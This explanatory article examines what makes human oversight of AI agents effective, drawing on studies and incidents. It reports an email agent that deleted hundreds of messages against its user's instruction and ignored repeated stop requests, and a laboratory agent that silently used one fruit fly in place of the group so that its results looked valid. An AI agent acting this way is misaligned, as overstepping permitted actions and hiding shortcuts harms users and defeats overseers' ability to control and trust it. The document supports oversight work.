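# What makes human oversight of AI agents effective: authority, evidence, time and intervention power

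## What is human oversight of an AI agent, and when is it effective?

Human oversight of an AI agent means that at least one person supervises the agent while it is in use and can step in to prevent harm. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out through tools such as files, browsers, code and payment systems. Unlike a chatbot that suggests which e-mails to delete, an agent with access to the mailbox can delete them. The person supervising, called the overseer, may be the user who started the task, an employee assigned to watch the system, or a specialist.

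Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and companies that sell agents tell their users to check the agents' work and approve important steps. Whether this oversight prevents any harm depends on what the overseer is allowed to do, what they can see, how much time they have and what they can stop.

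### How an agent turns a goal into actions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent then deleted and archived hundreds of messages without asking her.

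Her request was the goal. A language model interprets the goal and turns it into a plan, such as fetching the messages, sorting them and drawing up a list. The agent carries out the plan through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as an instruction to the mail program to move a message to the bin. Each call returns a result, which the model uses to pick the next step, sometimes changing the plan. The user gets an output at the end. Many agents also show a trace, a record of the plan, the stated reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

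In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) identify four points in this sequence where a person can step in. Before handing over the task, Yue could have given the agent read-only access to her mail. At the planning stage, she could have reviewed its list. During execution, she could have interrupted it, or the software could have used a permission prompt to ask for her approval before each deletion. Afterwards, she could have searched the bin and restored what she wanted. Oversight is difficult at all four points because the agent decides how to do the job, so the user may not know beforehand which steps to look for.

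Yue says the workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space. Her instruction to wait was lost as a result, she says. She watched the deletions from her phone and told the agent several times to stop, without effect, then finally ran to her computer and killed the processes there. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026), a message containing only the word "stop" would apparently have halted the agent, but Yue had tried only longer variants. The article also cautions that the whole story rests on her posts. The incident is useful as an illustration but is not evidence of how often such things happen.

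### In the loop and on the loop

The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. A company that licenses an e-mail agent for its sales staff is a deployer, while someone who uses one to tidy a private mailbox is not. The provider decides whether the system has a stop button, while the deployer decides who may press it and whether that person has to handle other tasks at the same time.

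The usual phrase for the human overseer's position is "human in the loop", which people use for quite different roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the system. Users of today's agents may do all three at once.

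Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing a human in the loop from a human on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux point out that these two arrangements are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the human is absent, the computer therefore acts only at level 6.

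By this definition, Yue was not in the loop, though she had good reason to think she was. The requirement for her approval was a sentence in the agent's memory, and once that sentence was gone, the agent could delete mail without asking her. From then on she was on the loop, but the switch to stop the agent was in another room.

A person on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when the overseer can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, and asynchronous when they review logs later and correct the system's future behaviour. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits before the agent acts, inspects what happened and revises the limits. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that agents make anticipatory oversight necessary. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of e-mails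 an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she gains little by delegating. If she looks only at weekly patterns, she sees a breach of confidentiality after it has happened. So she writes down in advance what the agent may answer, what it must decline and which messages it must pass to her. She still needs to be able to step in, since her rules also have to specify when the agent must stop and alert her.

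None of these positions guarantees oversight. A person who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it is still in the loop, because the process waits for the click. Baum and Laux use the term "overseer" only for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. If the agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

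Records that name a responsible person and contain no interventions are also not enough to tell excellent oversight from none at all. If an overseer carefully checks a hundred actions and correctly allows them all, the results are the same as if they had checked nothing.

### What counts as effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's operation. This implies a comparison with the same system doing the same work without the overseer. Under this definition, oversight can be partly effective. Yue killed the processes too late to prevent harm, but she limited it to hundreds of messages.

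Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

- Handover: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They need to know the situation well enough to continue safely.
- Error detection: the person notices inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. This is harder, because the system may carry on as if everything were in order.
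- Synergy: the person corrects the errors and leaves the good work alone, up to the point where human and system together do better than either would alone.

An overseer who rejected every action would let no errors through but would still fail to achieve synergy, because the agent would get no useful work done. Evaluations of people who review agents' actions should therefore measure at least how many harmful actions they stop and how many harmless ones they stop by mistake.

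### The four conditions, and whether all are needed

Measuring harm shows an organisation how its oversight went, but not what to give the overseer beforehand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Several later papers adopt these conditions.

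Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the case. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace where nobody acts on them. A costly option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.

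Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but an overseer who is able to intervene and doesn't know when to do so will prevent harm only by luck.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can a monotonous job. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however good the controls are. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that someone acting under another person's threat no longer controls their own actions.

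Finally, effective oversight requires fitting intentions, because a person can meet all the other conditions and still not want to prevent the harm. For example, a racist who supervises an admissions system might override it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. Conflicts of interest are a more ordinary problem. A personnel manager who must both fill posts with the best candidates and watch the hiring software for unfairness may find that one duty interferes with the other.

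Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

One way to test whether all four conditions are necessary is to remove them one at a time. Causal power is necessary, because an overseer without it can't avert anything. Epistemic access is easier to question, since somebody who switches the agent off every day at six, without knowing what it is doing, may still happen to interrupt a disastrous run. The need for fitting intentions can be questioned too, because an employee who cares nothing for the customers but is afraid of losing the job will block a wrong payment as firmly as a conscientious colleague would. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this employee does intend to block the payment, whatever the motive, and that this intention is fitting enough.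 They discuss a difficult case for self-control themselves, in which a worker slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured someone. They count the reflex as a decision, and offer a looser definition of self-control to readers who do not.

So only causal power is indispensable for averting a single harm. It is much more plausible that the other conditions are also necessary for averting harm reliably, and "reliably" is the word Sterz and colleagues use when they introduce the idea. When oversight is anticipatory, the conditions also apply at a different time. The head of the research group needs knowledge and power when she writes the rules, but not when they take effect.

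The claim that the four conditions are together sufficient for effective oversight is hard to test. The definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and "sufficient" causal connection, and the paper deliberately leaves these words open so that the account fits many settings. As a result, after any failure one can say that something was insufficient. The conditions therefore work well as a checklist but are weak at predicting whether oversight will be effective. There is a better reason for leaving competence off the list, since a competent person is simply one who is more likely to meet the conditions.

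Experimental support is thin and indirect. In the study behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This suggests the conditions are not independent, since removing choice also lowered participants' sense of knowing what was going on. But the study measured how participants felt about the crash, so it provides little evidence about how many crashes they would prevent. *Don't blame me* also proposes that knowledge and causal contribution may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance rather than prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. The broad agreement among the frameworks is limited evidence too, because Kevin Baum co-authored the four conditions, the Dagstuhl framework, the gate-and-switch taxonomy and the account of anticipatory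 oversight.

### Authority, evidence, time and intervention power

Passi and Singh draw a different list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention in failures. They stress that intervention depends on the other three. In one of their cases, an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the resulting figures fell within the accepted range. Anyone who checked only the output would have missed the fault, which the researchers found when they reviewed the agent's steps.

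These requirements can usefully be grouped into four things an organisation can provide. Authority is the overseer's recognised right to refuse, change or halt what the system does, and the organisation's backing when they use it. Evidence is the information that lets them judge what the system has done, is doing and is about to do. Time is the interval between when the evidence appears and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. Intervention power is a working means of refusing, changing, halting or reversing the system's actions.

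| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Part of causal power | A duty of the deployer, outside the four components | Part of "oversight capability" |
| Evidence | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Availability, detection and interpretation of information |
| Time | No condition of its own; time pressure weakens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | Contained in "timely" intervention | Timeliness of information; urgency of the intervention |
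| Intervention power | Causal power | Control, intervention | "Intervention feasibility" |
| Fits badly | Self-control, fitting intentions | Motivation and attention have no component | Willingness, listed under "oversight capability" |

Authority, the right to intervene, is different from intervention power, the ability to do so, although Sterz and colleagues put both under causal power. Either can exist without the other. For example, a junior clerk may have a stop button but no right to use it. Yue had complete authority over her own mailbox, but it is unclear whether she had intervention power. If the agent really ignored everything she could send from her phone, she lacked that power and needed a better remote control. If the single word "stop" would have worked, she had the power but didn't know how to use it, and a line of instructions on the screen would fix the problem.

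Motivation and attention are hard to place in any such scheme because they affect several conditions at once. Sterz and colleagues map the factors that help or hinder each condition, and they link motivation, exhaustion and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself) to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions alike. More evidence will not help an overseer who is too tired to take in what is already on the screen, and it may make things worse. A person may also have the formal right to halt an agent but be unwilling to use it because halting the agent means writing a report.

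An organisation can influence an overseer's motivation but cannot guarantee it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, and suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely. Of the four headings, willingness fits best under authority, and attention under the use of evidence. Both depend on the person, however, and can fail even when everything the organisation is supposed to provide is in place.

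### A worked example

The overseer needs all of these things in the same episode, so weaknesses compound. Suppose an agent is about to do something harmful and one person is responsible for preventing it. The numbers below are invented. Each is the probability of success at one step, given success at the steps above it. For example, 0.5 is the chance that the overseer recognises the danger, given that they have seen the evidence.

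| Step | Probability | Harm averted if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer sees the evidence | 0.9 | 27% |
| They recognise the danger | 0.5 | 48% |
| They are authorised and willing to act | 0.8 | 30% |
| They act in time | 0.7 | 34% |
| The intervention works | 0.95 | 25% |

The chance that the overseer averts the harm is the product, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 24%. Roughly three in four harmful actions therefore go through, even though each step has at least a 0.5 chance of success. A perfect stop button, which is what many people think of first, would raise the result only to 25%, while raising recognition from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 43%. Even an overseer with a 0.9 chance at every step would avert only 59% of harmful actions.

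Improving one step multiplies the result by the ratio of that step's new probability to its old one, so the step with the lowest probability has the most room for improvement. This holds only if the other probabilities stay the same, and in practice they may not. An overseer who studies the trace more thoroughly recognises more dangers but has less time to act on them. Issuing many more warnings may put the evidence in front of people more often but also teach them to ignore it.

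The calculation also treats harm as all or nothing, so stopping a deletion halfway or restoring messages from the bin doesn't improve the score. The 24% reflects only harmful actions, so an overseer could score well by halting the agent at the slightest doubt, even if this interrupted good work.

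## Who should oversee an agent, and with what authority?

An employee who oversees an AI agent needs three kinds of authority: the formal right to overrule it, the freedom to use that right without being penalised, and enough standing that other people obey her order to stop. An organisation can easily grant the formal right, for example in a job description, without the other two.

### The right, the freedom and the standing

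Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that reads applications, compares them with other records and drafts decisions. A case worker must approve each decision before the office sends it, and she can reject any draft. Her manager expects her to finish 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every seven and a half minutes. One day she spends half an hour on each of three drafts that look wrong, to find out why. She finishes only 51 files, so using her authority to overrule the agent counts against her. If she had approved the three drafts unread, she would have met her target, and the mistakes might never have come to light.

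She also finds that all three mistakes occurred because the agent treats seasonal wages as if the applicant earned them all year. She asks the IT department to suspend the agent, but IT will only act on a request from a head of department, who wants to see more than three cases first. In the meantime, the agent keeps drafting decisions for her colleagues. The office has a working off switch, but she lacks the authority to have it used.

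The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes similar problems in real offices in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of "fitting intentions", one of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. But it also traces the staff's motives to management's targets, so replacing the staff with better-intentioned people would have left the main problem in place.

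In Poland, public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisors had the authority to change a job seeker's category. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisors also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to overrule the system. A low override rate in such an office would therefore be poor evidence that the algorithm works well.

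Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm is an example of oversight without authority. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used the algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### What professionals do with a free hand

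People who are free to overrule an AI system may not use that freedom well. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI system, and whether they would accept the advice of a fair one.

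The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then acted as employers or lenders. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair. Employers were paid according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and lenders according to how much one had repaid.

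The same team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports how the professionals were divided: 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

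Even when the model graded the first applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model it came from.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic model shifted choices towards men and against Italians. The conference paper reports that the shift towards men ended in discrimination against women, while a passage in the longer report describes only a weaker bias against men. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this effect was about as strong with either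 model as with none.

Participants also judged their own oversight poorly. Those with the generic model rated it no less fair than those with the fair model did theirs, and participants' reported reliance on the advice had no significant relation to how much they followed it. An organisation may therefore learn very little by asking its overseers how vigilant they are.

The study's often-cited finding that overseers put their employer's interests above fairness comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers. Gaudeul and colleagues say these volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. The experiment itself could not have shown this, because it gave participants no company policy to follow and no manager to please. The EDPS summary of the study doesn't separate the interviews from the experiment. Thirteen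 interviews can suggest how company norms affect oversight, but they are too few to show how often this happens. The Robodebt and Polish cases make such an effect more credible, because managers there did push staff to accept the system's output.

The 55% figure shouldn't be generalised to other settings either. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people reviewing job applications picked a severely biased AI system's preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so reviewers had fewer reasons of their own to disagree with the advice. This may explain part of the gap, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

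### Choosing the overseer

Who oversees an agent matters if overseers' preferences and incentives affect what they approve. The main candidates differ in what they know, what they can change and what they gain when the agent goes ahead.

| Overseer | What they know | What they can change | What they gain from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | What they wanted, and the local details | The goal, the permissions and the individual steps of this task | The finished job |
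| An assigned reviewer | The rules and earlier cases, but the goal only second-hand | Single outputs or actions | A met quota and fewer arguments with colleagues |
| A domain expert | What a correct result looks like | Often nothing directly, if their role is advisory | Time for their own work |
| A central operations team | Patterns across many tasks and users | Access and settings for everyone, including suspension | A service without interruptions |
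| The provider | The system's design and known faults, but rarely the individual case | The model, the interface and the default settings | Revenue and a product that feels effortless |

The user is the obvious choice to oversee an agent when any harm would fall on the user. Summer Yue, for example, had good reason to protect her own inbox. The user is a less obvious choice when a recruiter uses an agent to reject applicants, because the recruiter gets a shorter list while the applicants bear the mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of agents must pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe. Even a conscientious user may find it hard to do both.

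The AI Act leaves the choice of overseer fairly open. According to a legal overview in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, overseers can be employees who use the system for their work or third parties, and the Act doesn't require private end-users to oversee the system. But Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

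Domain experts can spot mistakes that others would miss, as long as they stay in practice. But their expertise doesn't guarantee that they understand the system they oversee. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors. The EDPS reports that many of these doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

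The provider can correct a fault for every customer at once, which no employee of the deployer can do, but it also has a commercial reason to minimize interruptions. Passi and Singh observe that companies often build and market agents to be seamless, whereas oversight needs deliberate points where the user can stop and inspect the work. The provider is therefore well placed to build the controls, but it would be a poor sole judge of whether they are good enough.

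### Separating the roles, and what it costs

Role separation means the person who benefits from an action is not the one who approves it. A sales manager might use an agent to negotiate discounts, while someone in finance approves any discount above 10%. The finance employee doesn't earn commission on the sale and may notice things the sales manager has stopped seeing.

Having a second person check takes more time and adds to salaries. That person also has to work out what the first already knows, such as why a particular customer is worth keeping. Less obviously, each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

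Suppose, hypothetically, that a user working alone stops 60% of harmful actions, and a second reviewer stops half of those the user misses. Together they stop 80%. If the user becomes less careful because someone else will check later, and stops only 40%, the total falls to 70%. If the user stops only 20%, the total is 60%, the same as the careful user stopped alone. The second reviewer may also stop fewer than half, since the actions the user misses are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

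Separation is therefore most useful where the user gains at someone else's expense and a mistake would do serious harm. The AI Act requires verification by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. For an agent that tidies its user's own mailbox, a second approver would be a greater burden than the likely mistakes.

### Three layers of oversight

Even an independent reviewer can't see some failures by reviewing one action at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans.

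- Real-time oversight deals with the individual case. A radiologist sees that the system has missed a bleed and corrects the report before the patient comes to harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. A clinical safety officer notices that the system is getting worse over time, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require that the developers retrain the model.

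Discrimination shows why the systemic layer is necessary. If the benefits agent rejects 12% of equally eligible applicants from one region and 10% from another, a case worker who handles 20 files from each can expect 2.4 and 2 rejections, a difference too small for her to notice. An analyst with 10,000 files from each sees about 1,200 and 1,000, a difference too large to be chance. But the analyst's figures arrive too late for applicants who have already been rejected, and they won't reveal a single bizarre decision that the case worker would spot immediately.

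The layers describe roles, so one person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who corrects a report and also tells the safety officer about a recurring fault does both real-time and systemic oversight. Systemic oversight failed in the benefits office because the case worker found a pattern, but nobody with the power to suspend the agent had to respond to her.

Gaube and colleagues based a planning template on their framework and tried it out in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether organisations that use the layers have fewer accidents, so the case for layers rests mainly on the fact that different failures become visible at different scales.

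### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the person closest to the system is the easiest to blame, even if they had no real control over it. M. C. Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for the automated system's failure, which protects the organisations that built and deployed the system.

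Passi and Singh warn that users of agents are heading for this position. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control". A user who can pause an agent but can't tell what it has done is formally responsible for actions they had little chance of preventing.

Some overseers who take the blame are partly at fault, however. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber's system did too little to detect and counter such distraction. Blaming only the driver or only the company would leave part of the cause in place, because the driver could have watched the road and Uber could have expected that someone with almost nothing to do for hours would stop watching it.

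Passi and Singh want the builders and deployers of agents to share responsibility for oversight. Builders should make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it, and give users practical ways to limit an agent before it starts. Deployers should assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it requires, and should require access to records and independent review after an incident. They reason that whoever controls a condition of good oversight should answer for it. A case worker, for example, can't lower her own quota or redesign the agent's screen. Their fieldwork was in a laboratory, but this argument doesn't depend on the setting.

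One objection to making everyone responsible is that nobody may end up being held to account. After an accident, the provider can claim that the deployer ignored the instructions, the deployer can blame a confusing interface, and the employee can say that she had only seven minutes per file. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found the same kind of risk between just two formally designated overseers.

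This reply is a stronger objection to giving several people the same duty than to giving them different ones. An organisation can name one person to review a given type of action, one to decide on suspensions and one to investigate incidents, each with a deputy. It can also let any overseer halt the agent but allow only a named manager to restart it. This would give the case worker the authority she lacked, though it would also lead to some unnecessary halts. Failures that nobody's duty covers remain difficult, for instance when a provider's default setting causes harm only with a deployer's unusual data. Somebody independent then needs to be able to examine both sides' records.

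### Checks on the overseers

Even well-chosen overseers may be careless, biased or under pressure. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that institutions should plan for this. Democracies limit and check officials' power instead of relying on officials to be good people, and Laux wants to treat those who oversee AI similarly.

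Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides, ask overseers to justify them, and give overseers data on their own performance and biases. Organisations should also test the final decisions for discrimination, after the human has intervened, because a fair model can still lead to unfair results.

Such checks can easily undermine the freedom to overrule. If a case worker has to write a justification whenever she rejects the agent's draft, but never when she approves one, approval becomes easier and the office has recreated the Polish problem. A fairer check would sample approvals as well as rejections. It would also help if someone other than the manager who sets the daily target read the samples.

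The reviewer also needs a standard for judging the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether a deployer's overseer must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. A provider might consider a hiring system fair if it selects equal shares of men and women, while an overseer might care only whether equally qualified applicants have the same chance. If she overrides the system for that reason, the reviewer will record an error under the provider's standard but good oversight under hers. The deployer has to settle which standard applies before the agent starts work. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews similarly asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

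## What evidence does an overseer need?

An overseer with full authority to stop an agent still has to work out when to stop it. Suppose the agent in the benefits office can now send decisions as well as draft them, and it shows the case worker the prompt "Run send_batch 0417? Yes / No". She can't tell from the prompt which answer is right. She can approve out of habit, refuse out of caution or spend twenty minutes finding out what batch 0417 is.

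To judge the request she needs to know six things. A better prompt, with invented details, might supply them like this:

| What she needs | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|
| The goal as the agent understood it | End benefits for people whose yearly income is above the limit |
| Its assumptions | Yearly income is the latest monthly wage times twelve |
| The proposed action and its target | Send 38 letters and stop 38 payments; list attached |
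| The likely effect | 38 households receive no money on 1 November |
| Whether it can be reversed | Payments can restart a month later; letters cannot be recalled |
| An independent source to check against | The tax office's yearly income figures for the same 38 people |

Each row can expose a different mistake. A restated goal may show that the agent has lost an instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Seeing the assumption about wages lets the case worker spot the error with seasonal workers before any letter goes out. Knowing whether the action can be reversed helps the case worker decide how carefully to check the request.

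The tax figures matter most if the agent is wrong about something basic. If it has misread the applicants' wages, its goal, action and predicted effect will all fit the misreading, so the prompt will look coherent. If the tax figures put nine of the 38 people below the limit, she would have a reason to refuse that the agent could not have given her. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop.

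### What people miss in a full trace

Many agents show a long trace, and users have to find what matters in it themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well this works in three studies at Microsoft Research, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

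In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

Many of the aquarium mistakes came from the agent's assumptions. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, though residency affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

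The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. The study used different tasks for each design, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

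Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

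| Outcome | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when spotting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g measures the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. Participants spotted wrong answers 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, and individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds around their average, so g is roughly two-thirds. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

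An effect size describes the difference in this sample, and with only 12 people it could be quite far from the true effect. The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For speed, the interval includes zero, so the improvement may be due to chance. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the results don't show whether the interface helped. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That comparison was also one of several, which makes a chance finding more likely.

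The averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the original interface and the same number with the new one. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the original.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the new interface reassured people and so made them more confident. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's trace, so when the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the interface gave it a tick. The case worker's improved prompt has the same weakness, because a tidy presentation also makes the agent's mistakes more convincing. The study may have understated the difference between the interfaces, because participants could search the web and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday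 life.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Some web pages are designed to manipulate users, for example with a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such designs, known as dark patterns, on 16 mock shopping, video and social media sites with one dark pattern each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings of the agent, which they could pause, allow to continue as a sign of approval, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

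Compared with people working alone, supervisors avoided ten of the dark patterns more often, four equally often and two less often. The study counts the four ties among its 14 improvements. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the pre-ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone, but only 25% avoided a page that falsely implied users had to register, compared with 40% of people working alone. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

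These figures don't show how much the supervisors improved on the agent alone. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator by itself avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a supervisor, the avoidance rate was between 91% and 100% for those 11 patterns, but only between 25% and 82% for the five Operator had asked about. Much of the apparent benefit of human supervision may therefore have come from the agent's own caution. The supervisors did beat people working alone on four of those five patterns, perhaps because Operator's questions drew their attention to the right place.

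Supervisors also avoided some manipulations by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The study counted this as success, although it would have left a real user safe but with the shopping still to do.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and decided they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view, often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices.

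Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that confirmation requests show which parts of the page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. The user would then see the alternatives again, although they did not test such a prompt in the study.

### Before, during and after the run

The evidence also depends on when the overseer looks. A review after the run exposed the one-fly shortcut in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied. Such a review can draw on the complete record, but it comes late, and the record may be very long. Passi and Singh also cite an example in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

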